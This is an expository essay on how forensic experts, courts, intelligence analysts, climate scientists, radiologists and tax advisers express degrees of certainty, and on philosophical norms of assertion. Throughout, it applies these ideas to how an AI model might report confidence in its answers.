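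The department later wrote the ban into its Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports, a set of rules for each forensic discipline. The fingerprint rules also forbid examiners from claiming a zero error rate or calling their method infallible. But they let an examiner report a "source identification", meaning that two prints came from the same person, without attaching a number to it, such as a measured error rate.

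Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission's charter lapse in April 2017, before it could finish the job. The National District Attorneys Association welcomed this, complaining that defence interests had dominated the commission and that state and local practitioners had too few seats. Epstein, who was a member, confirms that experts in fingerprints and similar comparison disciplines were "notably absent", but he defends the choice because those disciplines had previously been left to define themselves.

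Some courts had already dropped the phrase. In *State v. DeLeon* (2014), Hawaii's supreme court reviewed decisions from other states and concluded that trial judges should not require a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" before admitting an expert's opinion. Judges may still exclude testimony based on "speculation or possibility", so they could exclude an expert who can say only that a chemical *might* have caused an illness. The passage that the commission quotes does not specify how much more than a possibility is required.

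### What the expert reports instead

The commission wanted certainty replaced with a statement about the examination, including the uncertainty in the measurement or data, the basis of the opinion and its limitations.

Reporting the method and its error rate works well for measurements. A toxicologist might report that a driver's blood contained 0.086% alcohol, that the laboratory's readings are nearly always within 0.004 percentage points of the true value, and that a nurse drew the blood two hours after the crash. Jurors can see that the whole range, from 0.082% to 0.090%, is above a legal limit of 0.08%. They can also see that the test did not directly measure the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash. The toxicologist doesn't have to tell them how certain they should be that the driver broke the law.

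An error rate is harder to report when the method is a person's judgement. A fingerprint examiner comparing two prints has no instrument reading with a margin of error. To learn how often examiners are wrong, someone has to test them on prints whose source is known and count the mistakes. For years the FBI instead maintained that its fingerprint method had an error rate of zero. In 2004 it matched a print from a bag of detonators, found after the Madrid bombings, to an American, Brandon Mayfield. About two weeks after his arrest, Spanish police identified an Algerian man as the source, and the FBI withdrew its identification. Epstein notes that a 2009 appeals court opinion still quoted testimony that the rate was zero.

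In many civil cases nobody could measure an error rate. Kevin Speer, the surgeon in *Griffin*, had no set of similar hospital injuries with known causes to check his reasoning against. On the commission's approach, he could have named the two explanations that fitted the injury, restraint and a seizure, and told the jury that the records supported neither. His 51% added nothing to this, and his testimony would have been more honest without it. But Griffin would still have lost in Pennsylvania, and might have lost elsewhere, because without the 51% nothing in his evidence favoured restraint over a seizure.

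### Judging the method

If experts no longer vouch for their own certainty, someone has to keep out bad methods, and in federal courts the judge does this under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court decision in a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The justices observed that "arguably, there are no certainties in science" and told judges to look at the method. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Under the older *Frye* test, which some states still use, general acceptance was the only criterion.

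Rule 702, as later amended, turned this approach into four requirements: knowledge that helps the jury, sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of them to the case. Neither *Daubert* nor the rule sets a maximum error rate. A judge may admit a method that errs one time in twenty and exclude another with the same error rate, depending on what else supports it. Judges must therefore still decide case by case how much is enough, but they now assess reliability rather than certainty.

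Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts left the requirements of Rule 702 for the jury to weigh instead of deciding themselves whether they were met. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote the judge's standard, "more likely than not", into the text of the rule.

The official notes to the 2023 amendment come close to the commission's position. They advise forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty, or of a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective and so open to error. They also advise judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. But the notes don't change laws that require experts to give an opinion to a particular degree of certainty, as Pennsylvania's does for malpractice claims.

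### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians have a precise way to report what a finding is worth without saying how probable the conclusion is. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the finding would be under two competing explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(finding, if the suspect is the source) ÷ P(finding, if someone else is the source)

Suppose a partial DNA profile from a crime scene matches a suspect, and one unrelated person in 10,000 would match it by chance. A match is practically certain if the suspect left the DNA. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000, so the match is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect left the DNA than if an unrelated person did.

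The probability that the suspect is the source of the DNA depends on the other evidence as well as the match. If one person in 10,000 would match by chance and the DNA could have come from anyone in a city of 500,000 people, about 50 others would match too. With no other evidence against the suspect, the probability that he is the source is about 1 in 51, or 2%. If other evidence has narrowed the possible sources to 100 people, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 10,000 gives odds of about 101 to 1, or a probability of 99%. Treating the 1 in 10,000 figure as the probability that the suspect is innocent is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

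The DNA analyst's finding is equally strong in both situations, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The probability of the conclusion is 2% in one and 99% in the other because of other evidence, which the analyst may know nothing about. This is the best reason not to ask the analyst how certain the conclusion is.

The laboratory's error rate also matters. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000, such errors are ten times as common as chance matches. The probability of a reported match for someone who isn't the source rises to about 0.0011, and the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 909. With 100 possible sources, the probability that the suspect left the DNA falls from 99% to about 90%. An expert who reports the rarity of the profile but not the laboratory's error rate greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

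### Machines as witnesses

Judges have begun to consider whether the same tests should apply to AI. Rule 702 already covers testimony from an expert who relies on an AI system. It doesn't clearly cover output that a party offers without an expert, for example when the operator of a facial recognition program, who doesn't know how it works, testifies that it found a match.

Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap and voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The published version would require "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales. Proskauer cites the committee's example of evidence the rule would cover, an AI diagnostic report that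 concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis.

By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Association for Justice feared that the term "machine-generated" would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Other critics thought the cost of technical experts would favour richer litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage unreliable AI evidence, presumably by giving parties a way to offer it without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony.

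People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department called it anticipatory, and one witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a copy of a phone's contents from the output of an AI tool that searches them for patterns and relationships, because the tool does an expert's work. Both accounts could be true, because most criminal cases end without a published opinion on the evidence.

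At its meeting on 7 May 2026 the committee favoured a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should exclude the output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But Furman reports that an expert could still get the output admitted by describing how developers trained the system and citing studies of its error rate.

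The committee did not put the new draft out for comment, but its members agreed unanimously to discuss it with technologists and trial lawyers in the autumn. Furman's committee decided in May not to seek action on the rule, and sent it for information only to the 3 and 4 June meeting of the Standing Committee, its parent body. Proskauer, however, attributes the decision to shelve the rule to the Standing Committee.

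Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, and it may never do so. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed a different solution, which Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would usually exclude the testimony. Bellin would extend that rule, and its exceptions for statements that courts have reason to trust, to statements by AI. Furman's committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine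 the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The same difficulty remains even if a judge finds the output reliable. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, written for the October 2026 symposium, asks whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to question. The committee's draft note suggests that an opponent could show inconsistencies in the system's earlier output. A chatbot's user can similarly ask the question again and compare the answers, although a model can repeat the same mistake.

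### An error rate for one answer

To follow the commission's approach, an assistant would need an error rate for its answers. One consideration in the draft note to Rule 707 is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". Similarity is hard to judge for an assistant that answers questions on any subject. Its error rate might be 5% on all factual questions, 1% on famous bridges and 20% on minor bridges in small towns. All three figures could be accurate, but the first two would mislead a user asking about a small-town bridge.

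Even within a narrow subject, one figure isn't enough. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 pairs of medicines, of which pharmacists know 100 to be dangerous together. The assistant catches 90 of the dangerous pairs and wrongly warns about 45 of the safe ones:

| Assistant's answer | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe together" | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| "Dangerous together" | 90 | 45 | 33% |
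| All answers | 945 | 55 | 5.5% |

The overall error rate of 5.5% overstates the risk that a reassurance is wrong and greatly understates the risk that a warning is wrong. The figures would also change if users asked mostly about pairs that a pharmacist had already flagged, because more of those pairs would be dangerous. A new version of the model would need a new test.

In the test case, the assistant is only 85% sure that the two medicines are safe together. A developer who reported the 1.2% error rate would hide the assistant's doubt about this pair, which may arise because one of the medicines is new. The better figure is the error rate among answers that the assistant holds with about 85% confidence, which is 15% if it is well calibrated. For an assistant, then, a calibrated confidence is itself an error rate, measured over answers of similar confidence instead of answers on a similar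 subject. The commission's approach also requires someone to measure that rate instead of relying only on the confidence the model reports.

Users would probably get more from the other parts of the report. An assistant can name the drug leaflet it consulted, say that its answer assumes an adult with healthy kidneys, and admit that it found nothing about the user's dose. The user can check each of these and may spot a wrong assumption. If the assistant answered from memory, it can say that instead of naming a document.

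An error rate is less helpful to someone who, unlike a juror, has to act on it without other evidence. A user who learns that 15 in 100 such answers are wrong must still decide whether to take the tablets. In the bridge example, "from memory, so worth checking" would help nearly as much as a percentage and be quicker to read.

The approach also gives the assistant no clear point at which to decline. If honest reporting is all that matters, it may answer both questions at 85%, or even at 30%, as long as it discloses the figure. Borrowing the judge's role from Rule 702 would set a limit, because the assistant would answer only where someone had shown its method to be reliable. But developers have far more reason to test drug interactions than the opening dates of small bridges, so an assistant under that rule might answer the question about the medicines and decline the one about the bridge,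 where a mistake would hardly matter.

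## Professions that grade their confidence on a published scale

An expert who knows their error rate still has to decide how to word an answer. Some professions settle the wording in advance by publishing a term for each level of confidence. Their experts may answer at any level, as long as they use the term for it. An analyst who thinks a coup is 70% probable writes "likely", and readers can look up what that means.

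US intelligence analysts, climate scientists, radiologists and tax advisers all grade their confidence on published scales. The scales measure different things, and only the radiologists' scale also sets out what should happen next.

### Two meanings of "very likely"

American intelligence agencies' flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of several that used the language of confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 the agencies made expressing it properly a requirement in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms.

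The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a similar list. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the list, and the panel kept it for its sixth report.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
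| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a probability of 85% "very likely", but a climate scientist would call it only "likely". If the probability were 40%, the analyst would call the event "unlikely" and the climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Each is correctly using their own profession's scale, so a reader has to know which scale applies.

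The IPCC's bands overlap, and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe their boundaries as "fuzzy". Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so a climate scientist who writes "likely" excludes only probabilities below about 66%. This suits an author who can establish a minimum probability but not a maximum. Intelligence analysts' bands meet only at their edges, so their "likely" also excludes a probability of 90%, which makes it more informative but easier to get wrong.

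The intelligence scale stops at 99%, but IPCC reports may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, when the evidence for it is overwhelming. The IPCC system therefore has a threshold for asserting a finding, though not a numerical one.

Neither body wants experts to keep quiet just because they might be wrong. ODNI tells analysts to present every judgment their readers would find useful, and not to avoid difficult ones in order to reduce the risk of error. An analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 30% should therefore report that a coup is unlikely, even though that opinion would be of no use in a Pennsylvania court.

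### How likely something is and how good the evidence is

Both bodies use "confidence" to mean the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the probability that the judgment is right. Anyone should give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and a person might also give each of two unfamiliar tennis players a 50% chance of winning their match. No research will change the figure for the coin, but checking the world rankings could move the figure for one of the players to 90%.

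The two estimates are equally useful to someone who has to bet immediately. If they can wait, the quality of the evidence matters because it shows whether looking further is likely to be worthwhile.

IPCC authors assess the evidence before they consider a probability. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. Where they can, they combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Readers should not treat these levels as probabilities. Authors normally add a likelihood term only when confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is too poor, they report "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

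ODNI bars analysts from stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" breaks the rule, because a reader could take "high confidence" as a comment on the odds. An analyst could instead write, "A coup is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because several independent sources agree." Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what new information would change their minds.

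IPCC authors differ in how they distinguish likelihood from confidence. Some treat "very likely" and "very high confidence" as nearly equivalent, using the first for numerical evidence and the second for everything else. Others use "very likely" for what a model shows and "confidence" for how far they trust the model. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed the panel's authors about how they interpret the terms. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the probabilities in the reports are neither all frequencies, as in classical statistics, nor all degrees of belief.

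Some risk researchers object to rating the evidence separately from the probability. They argue that if a probability expresses how strongly an expert believes something, it should already include her doubts about the evidence. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a glacier will disappear, but an expert sees a 20% chance that the model is unsound. If it is unsound, she would put the probability at 50%. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. Her doubts about the model lower the rating on the IPCC scale from "very likely" to "likely", so she doesn't need a second scale to express them.

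The objection is right for an immediate decision. But a reader can't tell from the 86% that one good study of the model could move her estimate to 95% or to 50%, and a government deciding whether to pay for that study would want to know. Experts should include their doubts in the probability and also describe the evidence. Using a word other than "confidence" for that description would remove much of the confusion.

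### A 2% chance of cancer

Radiologists who read breast scans use a system called BI-RADS, which gives each level of suspicion a fixed name and a recommended next step. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists these categories for a completed assessment:

| Category | Chance of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negative; 2 Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
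| 3 Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another look in six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis, usually a biopsy |
| 5 Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |

A radiologist who is 97% sure that a lump is harmless still recommends a biopsy, because the BI-RADS categories reflect that missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. An intelligence analyst who was equally sure would write that the lump is "almost certainly" harmless. Both statements are accurate, but a patient who read only the second might go home without a biopsy.

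Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any finding with more than a 2% chance of cancer, whether it falls in category 4 ("suspicious") or category 5. Category 4 alone includes findings with a 3% chance and findings with a 94% chance. That difference matters greatly to patients, so radiologists can subdivide the category into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (above 50%). The subdivisions also help doctors interpret the biopsy. A harmless result is more surprising after a 4C assessment, so the doctor has more reason to ask whether the needle missed.

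In the United States, federal regulation governs the wording. According to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a mammography report must contain the approved phrase or a listed equivalent. A number alone is not enough, and "4A" may accompany "suspicious" but not replace it.

Radiologists may also call a screening mammogram "incomplete" instead of giving a final assessment, but they have to specify whether they need more images or the patient's earlier mammograms. The American College of Radiology discourages using this category to put off a conclusion. A radiologist who has finished the mammogram and ultrasound but would like an MRI should give a final assessment and recommend the MRI alongside it. The assessment still stands if the patient never has the MRI. By contrast, if an assistant replies only "ask your pharmacist", a user who never asks the pharmacist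 gets no answer.

A finding's category does not always determine what is done about it. In the preface to an earlier edition, the American College of Radiology describes a finding that belongs in category 3 but is biopsied because the doctor or patient insists. The radiologist can respect their wishes without overstating the risk, so the record of how often "probably benign" findings are cancer stays accurate.

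### Tax positions that will probably lose

American tax advisers grade how well the law supports a position, such as a claim that an expense is deductible. Three of their standards matter most for penalties, and the regulations give a percentage for only one.

| Standard | Legal definition | Practitioners' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | More than "merely arguable" | 20–25%, or about one in three |
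| Substantial authority | Support is substantial relative to the opposing authorities | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Above 50% |

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines "substantial authority" and "more likely than not" in *Substantial understatement of income tax*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines "reasonable basis" and calls it a "relatively high standard".

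These estimates of a tax position's chance of success come from one law firm, Wood LLP, and are not law. The firm puts a "reasonable basis" at 20% or 25% in one article and at "roughly one in three" in another, *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*. For stronger opinions, it gives a position that "should" succeed about a 60% chance and describes one that "will" succeed as nearly assured. The Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, cautions that some of these terms have no clear definition and that the percentages commonly attached to them are approximate.

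An adviser can therefore support a position that will probably lose. Suppose a deduction would save a client $10,000 on a correct tax bill of $60,000, and the adviser gives it a 40% chance of winning in court. If the client claims it and loses, she owes the $10,000, usually with interest. She would ordinarily owe a 20% penalty ($2,000) as well, but substantial authority for the position protects her from it. If the position has only a reasonable basis, she can still avoid the penalty by disclosing it to the tax authorities, as The Tax Adviser's *The Accuracy-Related Penalty* explains.

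Advisers who prepare tax returns face similar rules. For a time, positions they did not disclose had to meet the "more likely than not" standard. Congress lowered this to substantial authority in 2008, as Foster Garvey's *New Bailout Law Bails Out More Than Just Financial Institutions* describes. Disclosed positions need only a reasonable basis. The rules are stricter where abuse is more likely. For certain transactions that taxpayers must report to the government, the statute reproduced by OpenJurist excuses the penalty only if the taxpayer disclosed the facts, had substantial authority and reasonably believed that the treatment was more likely than not correct.

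"Substantial authority" describes the state of the law, regardless of what the taxpayer believes. Under the eCFR text, more than one position on the same item can have substantial authority, so two advisers could properly support opposite answers. This is tolerable because a tax return is one side of a possible dispute. The government can examine the claim, and disclosure makes this easier. A taxpayer who loses can usually fix the problem by paying money, whereas a patient who takes the wrong medicines often can't undo the harm.

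### Checking the scale against results

Published scales work best for experts who make the same kind of judgment many times and later learn whether they were right. A radiologist who has put 1,000 findings in category 3 should eventually see no more than about 20 cancers among them. If there are 45, that radiologist has been calling too many findings "probably benign". Ten findings would show almost nothing, since even if the true cancer rate in the radiologist's category 3 findings were 4.5%, there would be a 63% chance of seeing no cancers among the ten.

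Radiologists differ considerably over which findings belong in category 3, so their category 3 assessments need to be checked against outcomes. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) added these outcomes to the basic audit it recommends for breast imaging practices.

Other professions find it harder to check their scales. Intelligence agencies can count how many "likely" events happened, but they have to pool coups, missile tests and elections to get enough cases, and a good record on elections might hide a bad one on coups. Nobody can yet score a climate projection for 2100. Many tax positions never reach a court, so advisers have few results to test whether "substantial authority" means 40%. A scale can still give experts in these fields a common vocabulary, but its percentages are less trustworthy.

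Another criticism is that readers don't adopt the official meanings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people may interpret a likelihood term differently when the possible consequences are more serious. The obvious remedy is to print the number next to the word, and IPCC authors are supposed to prefer a range such as 90–95% to a term from the scale when the information allows. Experiments on how people interpret such words help show whether this is enough.

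Qualified findings can also disappear before they reach most readers. IPCC authors use low-certainty terms fairly often in the chapters of their reports but almost never in the summaries for policymakers. They defend this by saying that space is short and governments want to know what is well established. The defence is reasonable for any single finding, but someone who reads only the summary will think climate science is more settled than the chapters suggest. An assistant could mislead users in the same way if it shortens its answers by cutting the doubtful parts first.

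### A draft scale for an assistant

An assistant that is 85% sure of its answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, whether the question is about the bridge or the medicines. Using the intelligence scale, it would say "very likely 1932" and "very likely safe". Using the IPCC scale, it would say "likely" for both. Neither scale accounts for the consequences of an error, which could be a spoiled quiz in the first case and a hospital visit in the second. The tax standards would be worse, because they would let an assistant support the answer "safe" when it is only 40% sure.

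A better scale would use likelihood terms where an error hardly matters and BI-RADS-style categories where it could injure someone. This draft borrows its bands for the bridge from the intelligence scale, with flat assertion added at the top and a single band for everything below 55%. Its 2% cut-off for the medicines comes from breast imaging:

| Chance of being wrong | Opening year of a bridge | Safety of two medicines |
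|---|---|---|
| Practically none | "1932" | "Yes, they are safe together" |
| Up to 2% | "Almost certainly 1932" | "Probably safe, but watch for these symptoms" |
| 2–5% | "Almost certainly 1932" | "Check with a pharmacist before combining them" |
| 5–20% | "Very likely 1932" | "Check with a pharmacist before combining them" |
| 20–45% | "Probably 1932" | "Check with a pharmacist before combining them" |
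| Above 45% | "I'm not sure, perhaps 1932" | "Check with a pharmacist before combining them" |

About the bridge, the assistant would reply, "It very likely opened in 1932. I'm relying on memory, so you may want to check the date if it matters." About the medicines, it would reply, "I recommend checking with a pharmacist before combining them. I think they are safe together, but there is about a 15% chance that I'm wrong, and I found nothing about your dose." Both replies are hedged and describe the evidence in words that a user can't mistake for a probability. Only the reply about the medicines recommends a step to take before acting.

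Such a scale would first need a definition of what its probabilities refer to. Every BI-RADS category concerns the chance of cancer, but "unsafe together" could mean mild drowsiness or internal bleeding. A 15% chance of drowsiness might call for a warning about driving, while the same chance of bleeding is a reason not to take the tablets.

Pharmacists or regulators would then need to set a cut-off for each kind of harm. The 2% in the draft has no basis in pharmacy. If the limit were so low that the assistant sent users to a pharmacist for half of the pairs of medicines they asked about, many would stop taking the advice seriously, including users whose medicines were dangerous together.

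The developer would also have to show that the assistant's percentages are accurate within each band, as a radiologist's audit does for category 3. If answers about medicines in the "up to 2%" band were wrong 10% of the time, users would be watching for symptoms when they should have called a pharmacist. Companies would also have to agree on a single scale. Otherwise, a user who switched assistants could find the same words used with different meanings, as readers of both intelligence assessments and climate reports already do.

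## The view that one may assert only what one knows

A published scale gives experts a word for each level of confidence, and the IPCC lets its authors omit the word when the evidence is overwhelming. Many philosophers think a speaker may state something without qualification only if they know it. On this view, no probability is high enough by itself, because a speaker can be almost sure of something without knowing it.

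The standard example is a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Before anyone has heard the result, a friend looks at your ticket and says, "Your ticket lost." She has a 99.9999% chance of being right, yet many people think she shouldn't say it. If she reads in a guidebook that a bridge opened in 1932 and tells you so, hardly anyone would object, although guidebooks make far more than one mistake in a million statements. A probability threshold can't explain both reactions, because any threshold low enough for her to assert the date would also be low enough for her to say that your ticket lost.

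Poor calibration isn't the problem either. If she told all million ticket holders that they had lost, she would be right 999,999 times, as often as her confidence implies, but the winner might believe her and throw the ticket away.

### Williamson's rule

Williamson (1996), in *Knowing and asserting*, looks for the rules of assertion as one might look for the rules of a game. He proposes a single rule, that one must assert something only if one knows it. Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, but without the authority to do so, like a person who gives orders to people they don't command.

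On most accounts, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, they have good grounds for it and they are not right by luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be correct doesn't know what time it is. In the lottery example, the friend is very likely to be right that your ticket lost, but she doesn't know it, so under the rule she should not assert it.

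Williamson also draws on the way people challenge assertions. Anyone who states something flatly can be asked "How do you know?", even if they never mentioned knowledge, and "I never said I knew" is a poor answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, a speaker who replies "Well, I think so" has retreated to a weaker claim. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, adds that "I don't know" is a good reply to "When did the bridge open?", even though the question was about the bridge, not the speaker. If asserting required only a good chance of being right, not knowing would be an odd reason for not answering.

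The remaining argument comes from G. E. Moore, who noticed that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd even though it could easily be true. The knowledge rule explains the absurdity, because a speaker who asserts that it is raining gives the impression of knowing it, and then denies knowing it.

The lottery argument is the weakest of these. Benton concedes that even some defenders of the rule have no strong objection to telling people that their tickets will lose. The conversational evidence is better, but it mainly shows that a flat statement sounds like a claim to know. A speaker might give that impression without knowing and still have done nothing wrong, which is roughly the position of the rival accounts.

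### Truth, reasonable belief and certainty

Weiner (2005) argues in *Must we know what we say?* that an assertion only has to be true. His best cases are predictions and guesses about the past. A fisherman who looks at the sky and says "It'll rain by noon" hardly knows that it will, but few people would reproach him if it did rain by then. Weiner explains the lottery and Moore's sentence by general norms of conversation. For example, saying "Your ticket lost" suggests that the speaker has heard the result. Some defenders of the knowledge rule reply that predicting is a different act from asserting, with its own rule.

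The truth rule is hard to follow because a speaker can judge what is true only from the evidence. It is better suited to evaluating assertions when the correct answers are known than to deciding what to assert.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, and Igor Douven argue that an assertion must be reasonable to believe, or credible, but needn't be known or even true. Someone who repeats a date from a good encyclopedia seems to have done nothing wrong if the date turns out to be a misprint. Williamson replies that this speaker broke the rule but has a good excuse. Critics object that defenders of the rule could dismiss almost any counterexample this way. The dispute matters little for the design of an assistant, since no instruction can help it avoid a mistake it could not detect.

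Lackey's own rule doesn't even require the speaker to believe what they say. In her best-known example, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds tells her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe this, so she can't know it, but she seems to be doing her job well.

Language models appear to expect speakers to follow their beliefs instead. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a similar case, in which a woman, Robin, has good evidence for something but believes the opposite. For example, she has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. Nearly all the models answered that she might say it wasn't safe. But the researchers asked how *likely* Robin was to say each sentence, so the models may have been predicting how people talk rather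 than judging how they should.

The same researchers found that most of the models treated "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" as odd, but accepted it far more often when the speaker, Robin, was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Some models seem to have memorised the puzzle from philosophy, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. A model that can state a rule of assertion may not follow it when answering questions.

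The certainty rule is stricter than Williamson's. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, points out that "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds about as bad as Moore's sentence. He distinguishes subjective certainty, which is the highest degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, which is knowledge based on evidence that gives the highest degree of justification. He argues that people can know things without being certain of them. In an example he takes from Peter Unger, a student hesitantly tells an examiner that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. The student knows this, having read it and remembered it, but isn't certain of it. The student may therefore say "1066" flatly under the knowledge rule but not under the certainty rule.

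One objection is that people often assert things but are rarely certain of anything. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet defends a view like Stanley's by arguing that what counts as certain varies with the context. A date might be certain enough for a pub quiz but not for a court.

The four rules come apart when someone says flatly that the bridge opened in 1932. The last row gives the lottery for comparison, and "certainty" here means epistemic certainty:

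| Situation | Knowledge | Truth | Reasonable belief | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker guesses and happens to be right | No | Yes | No | No |
| A reliable book has a misprint, and the year was 1933 | No | No | Yes | No |
| The speaker remembers the right year but isn't certain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Your ticket lost", said of a losing ticket before the result is out | No | Yes | Yes | No |

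Some philosophers doubt that one fixed standard covers every assertion. Sanford Goldberg thinks the standard depends partly on what the people in the conversation can reasonably take each other to need. It is often knowledge, but sometimes less or more. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that wrong assertions are wrong for the same reasons as other wrong actions. If so, deciding how sure to be before telling someone that two medicines are safe together is like deciding how sure to be before handing them over. The answer would then depend largely on how much harm a mistake would do.

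### The blue bus

A verdict is also a kind of flat statement, and courts have been reluctant to base one on statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver blamed a bus for her accident but couldn't identify the bus. She sued the company that held the licence for the bus line on that street. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favour her, but held that this was not enough.

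Lawyers and philosophers usually discuss a simplified version, which the law professor Laurence Tribe made famous in 1971. A blue bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence about who owns the bus is that one company owns 80% of the blue buses in town. The probability that the bus belongs to that company is well above the 50% that a civil case requires, yet most people would hesitate to make the company pay. They would hesitate much less if an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time had identified the bus as the company's.

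The knowledge rule offers an explanation. A verdict against the company states that its bus hit the pedestrian, and nobody can know that from the company's share of the buses. That share would be 80% whichever company's bus hit the pedestrian, whereas the eyewitness would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to another company. DNA evidence is also statistical, but it resembles the eyewitness's testimony because the test would probably not have matched if someone else had left the DNA.

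This may be the reason missing from Justice O'Brien's opinion in *McMahon*, the Pennsylvania case about a doctor who said that a collision "probably" caused a patient's arthritis. If jurors may find as fact only what somebody knows, a doctor who says "probably" has told them that he doesn't know. But the same reasoning would rule out the "more likely than not" standard, which allows jurors to find for a plaintiff when they don't know that she is right.

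A more serious objection is that refusing to act on statistics produces more wrong verdicts. Suppose there are 100 such accidents, and the company's buses cause 80 of them. Courts would be wrong 20 times if they always found against the company, but 80 times if they never did, and 80 injured people would then get nothing from the company that hit them. A court that cared only about the number of errors would have to act on the statistics.

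Courts have a reason to care about more than that number. If they always found against the larger company, it would pay for accidents that its rival caused. The rival would never pay for any, so its drivers would have less reason to be careful. This argument supports the courts' reluctance but doesn't depend on any claim about knowledge. It also has little bearing on an assistant, because an assistant's answer about when a bridge opened doesn't affect the opening date.

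A court must find for one side or the other, but an assistant can say, "There's about an 80% chance that it was their bus." This gives the user all the information in the statistics without claiming to know whose bus it was. The knowledge rule is therefore much less of a drawback in conversation than in court, provided that the assistant hedges when it doesn't know, rather than declining to answer.

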